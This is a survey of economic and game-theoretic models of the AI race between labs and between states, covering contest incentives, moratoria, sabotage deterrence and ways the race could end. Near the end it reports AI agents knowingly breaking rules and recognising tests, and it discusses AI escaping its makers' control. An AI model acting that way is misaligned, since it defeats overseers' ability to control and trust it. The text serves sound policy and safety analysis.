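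Extra research brings the finish closer, but by less than one might expect. Each lab's computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab does its later research with more chips. Gan also assumes that it takes four times the computing to double the speed of research. Cutting research from 50% of capacity to 25% therefore delays the finish by only four months, from 18 months to 22.

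The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over the AI. In the baseline, half of it comes from having a capable system in use and half from training the next one, whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A slower lab has therefore done more safety research by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there, exposed to the remaining danger.

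The *value of a month*, *V*, is the net benefit of delay, measured by how far the total danger falls if the whole industry takes one month longer. When *V* is 1%, a month's delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1% of its current level. At the racing pace in the baseline, *V* is 8.3%, so another month would raise that chance from 25% to about 27%.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The prize goes to lab *n* with probability

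*p*ₙ = exp(−κ*T*ₙ) / Σ exp(−κ*T*ₘ),

where *T*ₙ is the date on which lab *n* finishes and the sum runs over all the labs. Economists call this a logit contest. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), so κ measures the contest's sensitivity to speed. If κ is 0, the prize is a lottery. If κ is very large, the first lab to finish almost always wins. The baseline value is 0.075 per month, which means that a lab a full year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. Speed helps in this contest, but a lead is far from decisive.

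### What a month is worth to one lab

Suppose three labs each have a business worth $100 billion and are competing for a prize worth $300 billion. The dollar amounts are invented, but their proportions match the baseline. With equal chances of winning, each lab expects $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. One lab considers finishing a month earlier while the others keep to their planned dates.

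Money that comes a month sooner is worth slightly more. At the model's discount rate, *r*, of 0.25% a month, the lab gains 0.25% of its stake, or $0.5 billion.

Finishing earlier also raises the company's chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion, or 2.5% of its stake. Its rivals' combined chances fall by the same amount, so the industry as a whole gains nothing.

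Against these gains stands the extra danger. If all three labs finished a month earlier, the total danger would rise by *V*. One lab acting alone adds a third of that, so it expects to lose *V*/3 of its stake. Each of its rivals also loses *V*/3, but the lab ignores their losses. It stops speeding up when its own costs and gains are equal:

*V*/3 = 0.25% + 2.5%, so *V* = 8.25%.

With *N* labs, the improvement in a lab's odds is κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², and its stake is *B* + Π/*N*. Multiplying the improvement by Π and dividing by the stake gives a gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own. In the example π is 300/600, or a half. Setting *V*/*N* equal to *r* plus this gain, and multiplying through by *N*, gives Gan's condition for a race in equilibrium:

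*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The term *Nr* is the sum of ordinary discounting, *r*, and an extra (*N* − 1)*r* that arises because each lab ignores the danger it adds for the others. The last term in the expression comes from the contest for the prize. In the baseline, discounting contributes 0.25%, the ignored danger 0.5% and the contest 7.5%.

A common rule that sets one research share for every lab changes the calculation. Since all the labs speed up or slow down together, nobody's odds change, and the rule takes account of all the danger. The labs' joint payoff is then highest where

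*V* = *r*.

Under the common rule, the labs keep slowing down until another month would improve their chance of survival by only 0.25%, whereas racing labs refuse a delay that would improve it by 8%.

This common rule serves only the labs' interests, since it leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. In the dollar example, after discounting and allowing for catastrophe, each lab can expect about $159 billion under the rule, compared with about $48 billion from racing. A company that asks for regulation may therefore be acting in its own interest.

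### The calibration

The table gives results for three labs.

| Case | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
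| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the 50% research share.

The research shares at the bottom of the table can be so low because a lab's computing capacity doubles every six months. After 69 months it is nearly 3,000 times what it was at the start, so a lab could finish by then with 0.06% of its computing. The model assumes that labs would keep buying chips at this rate even if they had agreed not to use them for a race. If investment slowed as well, finishing would take longer. A rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months would achieve much less, with a 47% chance of catastrophe at best.

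In the model, delay is valuable only because labs learn about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, waiting would just prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because the AI available by then could help keep its successors safe.

### Halving the prize

The condition depends on the sensitivity of the contest, κ, and the prize's share, π, only through their product. The assumed racing speed requires that product to be 3.75% a month. A sensitivity of 7.5% with a prize share of a half meets this requirement, as does a sensitivity of 15% with a prize share of a quarter, so we can't distinguish between the two from the labs' speed alone.

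Halving the prize share therefore has the same effect as halving the sensitivity, which the table shows. The takeoff period lengthens to 29.4 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%.

This gives a rough idea of what sharing could do, although Gan doesn't model a sharing agreement. Suppose the three labs in the dollar example agreed to split half the prize equally, whoever won. Each would be sure of $150 billion if no catastrophe occurred, and only $150 billion would depend on winning. The share of the total that depends on winning would fall from a half to a quarter. On the scale used for enmity, the winner's advantage would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If they split the whole prize equally, nothing would depend on winning, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%, as in a race without a contest. This assumes that every lab believes the winner will pay.

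### How much of the danger is due to the contest?

The risk is 75% when the labs race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the labs instead start by counting all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

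The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. Much of the danger exists only when both forces are present, so neither 91% nor 39% is the correct answer.

The baseline also builds in a large role for the contest. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing into capability research and picks the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. Discounting and the ignored danger can account for a *V* of only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5%. A critic could instead attribute that 7.5% to some other reason for labs to hurry, such as pressure from investors or enthusiasm.

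The contest also matters less when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%. When it is removed first, its contribution falls to 35% at a risk of 15%, and to zero at about 12%. At that level, delay adds so little safety that discounting and the ignored danger alone would push the labs to the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. Gan replies that those estimates cover every way AI might develop, and that a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than the average. That is reasonable, but the case for blaming the contest then depends on racing being considerably more dangerous than the survey estimates.

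In principle, having every lab publish each research finding immediately could remove both forces. No lab could get ahead. Each lab's work would also advance the whole industry, so the ratio of added danger to time saved would be the same for the lab as for everyone. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs release findings after a delay and keep some private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

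Requiring more safety work helps less. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, racing labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

### Racing at a loss

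Labs in this model lose most of their expected wealth by racing, but their wealth can't fall below zero. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, firms race even at an expected loss when the market is above a critical size.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 30. If it goes well, the firm that built it gains 10. Building it is worth 5 − 15 = −10 on average, which is worse than the 0 each firm would get if nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −15, so if someone is going to build AGI, each firm would rather be the builder. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, said in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

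Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk on one side of the critical size and increases it on the other. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources are most likely to help when there are few competitors, because each firm can then pursue both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms first and then supporting them. The researchers also see merit in a government project that puts safety first, since it could make private competitors more cautious.

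*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy AI as quickly as possible despite an expected loss. A larger catastrophe does not restore restraint, even if it threatens everyone's survival, but private liability can if the law is well designed. Likewise, in the example above, a loss of 30 that falls on every firm does not make building worse than watching a rival build, but a penalty of more than 5 that falls only on the builder does.

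### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding labs increases speed, and Gan reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces each lab's share of the industry's danger, so each lab ignores more of the harm from its own speed. The value of *V* at which labs stop slowing down is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

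Yet *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case. Polborn also co-wrote the model in which more firms increase the risk, so the results must differ because of their assumptions.

In the 2025 model, every player develops a version of the technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the competition that follows, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, all players suffer a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player who loosens restrictions further than everyone else therefore bears the full loss from the added risk, however many rivals there are. The gain from doing so shrinks as the number of players grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat everyone.

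The table compares the two results. In Polborn's example, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the competition strongly favours the most powerful technology.

| Competitors | Risk of catastrophe, Gan | Risk of catastrophe, Polborn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 81% | 32% |

The two examples use different inputs, so we can compare the directions of their results but not the levels. The right-hand column shows the safest equilibrium in each case. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because a player gains nothing by being careful when someone else is not. The result also requires that the gain from winning be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe, which seems a mild assumption when the catastrophe is human extinction.

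The disagreement is partly about how disasters happen. Gan adds up the danger from all the labs and, in the baseline, keeps the total the same when labs are added, so each lab accounts for less of it. If each lab carries a fixed amount of danger instead, the pressure from the contest is greatest with three labs and declines after that. This brings the two models closer together, although the total risk still rises in the cases calculated, up to five labs, because more labs could cause a disaster. A merger of two leading labs would therefore make the race safer if danger adds up across labs, but could make things worse if danger depends only on the most reckless one.

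Polborn also finds that all players end up equally reckless, and that their recklessness depends only on the player who most wants to win. The others can't make the world safer by being more careful than that player, so they match it to keep their chances of winning. If that holds for AI companies, a sharing agreement that satisfied every company except the most ambitious would not make any of them less reckless.

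### When can two firms slow down without a government?

In all these models, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each company chooses only once, so its rivals can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment.

In their model, a safety threshold advances at a constant speed, *g*, which is between 0 and the firms' maximum speed of 1. There is no danger unless a firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may strike at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. Each firm can either race, moving at full speed, or pace, moving along with the threshold.

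Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant, λ. If both race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g* and their profits by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this increase in profit growth, racing together is more profitable than pacing together, and no equilibrium of the basic model has them pace forever.

The calculation is different for a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. If that firm is ahead, it can remove the danger for a while by slowing to the threshold, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. If λ is no greater than this, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race.

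With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race. At 1.2, both firms pacing is an equilibrium, but both racing no longer is. At 0.8, both outcomes are equilibria. Each firm would earn more if both paced, but a firm that expects the other to race will race too.

The range where a mutually harmful race is possible is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it exists only because each firm takes profits from the other. If the firms grew only by finding new customers, with α near 1 and β near 0, both cutoffs would be close to 0.5, and the firms would race only when racing was more profitable for both. In Gan's model, a stronger contest makes the labs go faster unless they are already at their limit, but here it makes a harmful race possible without making it inevitable.

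The two models also differ on whether a voluntary agreement can last. Gan concludes that a pledge to keep to the common pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a pledge can hold if each firm threatens to race forever once the other breaks it. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, this threat is credible and enough to keep both firms pacing. The results differ mainly because nobody can retaliate in Gan's model.

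A firm can retaliate only if it finds out in time that a rival has broken the agreement. Companies often use new systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a rival's progress is hidden. A firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead during the delay and keep it. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.6 only if the delay is less than about 0.09, measured in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

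This is a reason to favour openness, despite the information hazard that Armstrong and colleagues found. Knowing a rival's progress also makes cheating less rewarding when firms can respond to one another.

Faster progress on safety also has different effects in the two models. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, Gan's racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing. The risk falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had not sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm that keeps pace with a faster-moving threshold gives up less growth.

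The models differ again about what happens if one company slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down too, and can leave everyone better off. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab makes only a small cut, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with each lab's existing business, and speed up when it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize worth three times the existing business, which is also the model's baseline.

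For Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's response depends on what it expects its rival to do. A leader close to the threshold may slow down and let its rival catch up if it expects them to pace together afterwards. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it may only lose its lead by slowing down. A leader already far past the threshold will keep racing in either case, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime.

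Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments are less likely than companies to let a rival's inspectors into their laboratories, so each side would probably take longer to notice a breach by the other.

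## Are states bound to race, and how could such a race end?

People who think the United States and China can't avoid a race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But the two countries may instead be in a *stag hunt*, also known as a trust dilemma. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it. Either can leave to catch a rabbit, but then the other goes hungry. Each prefers to wait if the other does, but will go after the rabbit if he doubts that the other will wait. States in a stag hunt don't have to race, though they may do so out of mistrust.

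### What turns one game into the other?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that a small change in the payoffs can determine which of the two games countries are playing. In their model, two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Countries on the same path are equally likely to win, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

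Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 25% and *c* is 1. Two cautious countries can expect 6 each. A country that accelerates alone can expect 75% of 10 plus 25% of 2, minus 1, which is 7. The first country's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second is cautious | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First is cautious** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **First accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now raise only the loser's payoff, from 2 to 8.

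| | Second is cautious | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First is cautious** | 9, 9 | 7.5, 8.5 |
| **First accelerates** | 8.5, 7.5 | 8, 8 |

A country with a cautious rival now does better by staying cautious, so the game is a stag hunt. Raising only the harm from a disaster has the same effect. If *c* rises from 1 to 3 in the first table, each country still gets 6 when both are cautious, but a country that accelerates alone gets only 5.

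By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt when the left side is smaller than *c*. A quarrel over who should benefit matters here because it lowers *B*. In the example with *c* = 1, mutual caution is stable only if the loser expects more than 6.

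Even in the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. One accelerating country already exposes both to the full danger, so a second adds nothing to it. In the second table, a country should be cautious only if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will be cautious too. In the version where a disaster does more harm, that threshold is 67%.

In a longer version of the model, each country earns a payoff in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the countries in the first table keep to their chosen paths throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable if it earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, mutual caution must earn at least 1 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, threatening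 to race permanently after a breach can also help sustain restraint, provided each side can detect a breach.

Repetition has the opposite effect in a second RAND model, from Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a game in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Playing the game repeatedly makes the rivalry worse, as do pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons". Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time. In both RAND models, a large enough shared danger can make restraint rational.

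Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody will build AGI. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a pause in which nobody does. A state that breaks this pause alone is sure to build AGI first, so it can ignore the loser's payoff and weigh only victory against disaster. If it thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, it should keep the pause whenever the risk of disaster is above 10%.

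Better treatment for the loser makes even a complete halt easier to keep, because a state needs less confidence that its rival will also pause. Suppose victory is worth 1 and disaster −9, racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, and the two states are equally likely to win if both race. If losing is worth −1, a state should pause only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is worth 0, 29% confidence is enough.

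### How bad must a catastrophe be before states stop?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues calculate when self-interest would lead two states to accept a moratorium. As in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a safe victory is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. But a catastrophe is worth −*C* instead of 0, so it can be much worse than total defeat.

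Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. If a pausing state wins, there is none. The pause is temporary, so one side eventually wins even if both pause. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how much luck matters. With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance. Racing against a pausing rival is worth an extra 0.15 of capability, which raises a level state's chance from 50% to 82%.

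Suppose two evenly matched rivals each want everything, so *W* is 1. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1, racing alone yields 0.57, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it means a loss of 2, racing alone yields 0.45, and the game is a stag hunt.

The table applies the model's formulas to four cases. It gives the lowest cost of catastrophe, *C*, at which a state prefers to pause.

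| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival, *W* = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level with its rival, *W* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, *W* = 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance, *W* = 1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The second row describes rivals who each expect 40% of the gains if they lose. If they expected only 5%, the first threshold would be 1.5 instead of 0.6. So if both governments think a catastrophe would be about as bad as victory would be good (*C* = 1), a mutual pause is stable if the loser expects 40% but not if it expects 5%. In this model, disagreement over how to share the gains can be enough to rule out a moratorium.

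The leader is more willing to pause than the laggard because it will probably still win afterwards, while the laggard would give up its best chance to overtake. If the loss from a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. Above 3.6, both pause.

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about leaders, using a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may reasonably run, but two runners on the starting line should agree to cancel. The models differ because cancelling the footrace forfeits the prize, while the moratorium only postpones it. An American government with a large lead might therefore accept a pause that preserved its lead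 but refuse a permanent ban. In both models, a mutual pause is easiest to agree on when the rivals are level.

More luck also favours a pause. For level rivals with *W* = 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ measures luck.

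They also argue that governments are coming to see catastrophe as worse. They cite expert warnings, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. None of this evidence shows how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 Donald Trump was still insisting that America would continue to lead China "and all others". One unworried government is also enough to prevent a pause between evenly matched rivals. If one side rates the harm of catastrophe at 5 and the other at 1, the second will race, and so the first will too.

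### Why might fear of catastrophe fail to slow a race?

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how the suicide region mentioned earlier arises. A state decides whether to deploy an AI worth *V*. The AI works as intended with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of *D*. Deployment costs *I*, and the state that comes second receives a share, *S*, of the value. The two payoffs are

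deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). The suicide region is the range of *V* between these two thresholds.

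Suppose an AI costs 8 to deploy and has an 80% chance of working. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe that does 100 in harm to each state. If it works, the state that lost the race gets nothing. Deploying is then better than no one deploying only if the AI is worth more than 35 to the winner, but states will deploy it if it is worth more than 10, because otherwise their rival will. At a value of 20, for example, deploying yields −12 on average, while letting the rival deploy yields −20. If a catastrophe does 200 in harm instead, deployment isn't worthwhile until the AI is worth 60, but states still deploy above 10.

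The suicide region shrinks as the loser's share of the value grows. It runs from about 11 to 37 if the loser gets 5%, but only from 50 to 58 if the loser gets 40%, and it disappears at about 42%.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, would not stop the race. The winner would still take nearly everything. The disaster would show states how bad a catastrophe could be, but that would change only *D*, which cancels out. It might also convince states that their AI is less safe than they had thought, but the effect would be modest. If they lowered their estimate of its chance of working from 80% to 50%, they would deploy at a value of 16 instead of 10.

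Distrust of a rival's safety standards strengthens the incentive to race. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 60%, it would deploy even a worthless AI, because its expected loss is 28 if it deploys and 40 if it waits. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a government that fears AI and trusts its own competence may race hardest.

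All of this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan says the 2025 RAND model by Abraham and colleagues covers the choice to start racing, while Tan's own model covers a race already under way. If the rival would hold back too, waiting would yield 0, and deploying at an expected loss of 12 would be a mistake. Waiting would be better even if the rival delayed only a year and then had a 90% chance of success, because the loss would be 10 instead of 12. So the model explains why states that think their rival is unstoppable would ignore a shared danger, but it does not show that the rival is unstoppable.

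### The case for winning

Advocates of racing may accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that a dictatorship's victory could be permanent. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

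Those who think states are bound to race also expect any treaty to fail when it matters most. According to Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. Each will then be tempted to break the treaty, and will expect its rivals to do so. He doubts that countries that have struggled to agree on climate change could agree on something much harder.

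Hunter Ash, another advocate of racing, argues that nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. A country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate with them if attacked. But if building superintelligence is the same as using it, a state that kept to a pause would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Many advocates also think a comfortable lead would give a democracy time to make its AI safe before anyone caught up.

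Two of their opponents, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, give a numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap*. An American government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. The table extends this example by assuming that a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control.

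| American choice | Loss of control | Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Build, and be sure of finishing first | 10% | 0% |
| Build, with a 70% chance of finishing first | 10% | 27% |
| Hold back, with a 20% chance that China builds | 2% | 18% |
| Hold back, with an 80% chance that China builds | 8% | 72% |

Leaving aside the benefits of an American victory, a sure win is better than the 20% case only if Chinese dominance is at least 44% as bad as extinction. If America has only a 70% chance of winning, building is worse than the 20% case on both counts, but building is still much better than holding back while China probably builds. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on what China would do if America stopped, and the public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first is weak.

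In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Ash's figure of 50% is also correct only if doom is no worse than victory is good. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to a unilateral halt, but it does not apply to a halt that binds both countries.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

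Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. They argue that if both are true, a racing state faces three dangers, one after another.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the AI is finished. The leading state can avoid an attack if its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, can't see the project, or expects to win. But if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, the leading state has nobody to race. Hiding the project would be very hard, because it would need enormous data centers and many people. If the rival expects to win, the race is too close to leave time for safety. Good security gives the rival more reason to destroy the technology, because it can't steal it.

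A state that avoids war may still lose control of its AI. The fast progress that makes a lead decisive also leaves the least time to learn how to control the AI. An AI able to defeat the Chinese armed forces would be extremely dangerous to the country that built it.

If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home. An American victory might then end the democracy it was meant to protect. If each of these three dangers had a one-in-five chance of coming true, the country would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all three.

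Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state receives 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it cooperates alone. On these numbers, a state should cooperate if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. They therefore think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

But the confidence a state needs also depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone, the outcome advocates of racing fear most. If that outcome is worth −71 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from 11% to 90%. The dangers of a race therefore give states good reasons to prefer an agreement without making it safe to trust one.

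These arguments are also more persuasive to some governments than to others. The risk of losing democracy at home won't deter a government that isn't democratic. An advocate of racing could also drop the claim that the advantage would be decisive, and argue for pursuing a smaller one. This would weaken the argument that a rival will attack, but it would remove the main reason for accepting so much risk.

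Researchers disagree about whether inspections could provide enough confidence. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project's size would make it easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to see economic and military secrets. In the same volume, Miles Brundage adds that inspectors probably can't tell what a data center's chips are doing from outside signals alone. Companies already build the largest data centers for commercial use, so size is a poor guide to purpose. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or the software.

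### Five ways the race could end

*Loss of control.* States could lose control of AI only if it became able to resist its makers before they learned to align it reliably. This is more likely if developers give up safety for speed, but a state could also lose control without any rival. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules, and note that leading systems can often tell when people are testing them. These incidents show that present methods are imperfect, though not that superintelligence would escape control. Neither side benefits from losing control, whatever they have agreed about sharing the benefits of AI.

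The race could end in *domination by one side*. For this to happen, the winner must keep control of its AI and have a decisive lead, and the losers must fail to steal the technology, catch up or destroy the project in time. How the losers fare then depends on the winner's goodwill or on promises it can't easily break.

*Preventive attack or sabotage.* A state may strike first if it believes that a rival is close to a decisive advantage and that an attack could stop it. James Fearon argues that superhuman AI could never disarm a nuclear power. Even if he is right, fear of being disarmed could still cause a war, as Karl Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

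Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion could convince skeptical leaders. Most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war. In a war game cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though the players risked nothing by starting a war.

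Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to create stability. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to disable its AI project. They could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. If every state expects this, none gains by trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM rivals retaliate before anyone has the weapon. This could answer Ash's objection that a state can't retaliate against a finished superintelligence.

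States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Neither target had nuclear weapons to respond with, so these cases don't show that mutual sabotage would be stable. The same paper notes that each side would need to be able to see and disrupt what its rival was doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing because it slows both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In Root's model, mutual sabotage is stable but leaves both countries poorer than cooperation would.

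A leader can also make an attack less attractive by showing that it wouldn't abuse a victory, as *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes. Suppose a rival rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 30. It has reason to attack if it sees more than a 30% chance that the leader will dominate it. Lowering its estimate to 25% would be enough to prevent an attack, even though the rival would still be far from trusting the leader. The reassurance also only needs to last until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the rival catches up.

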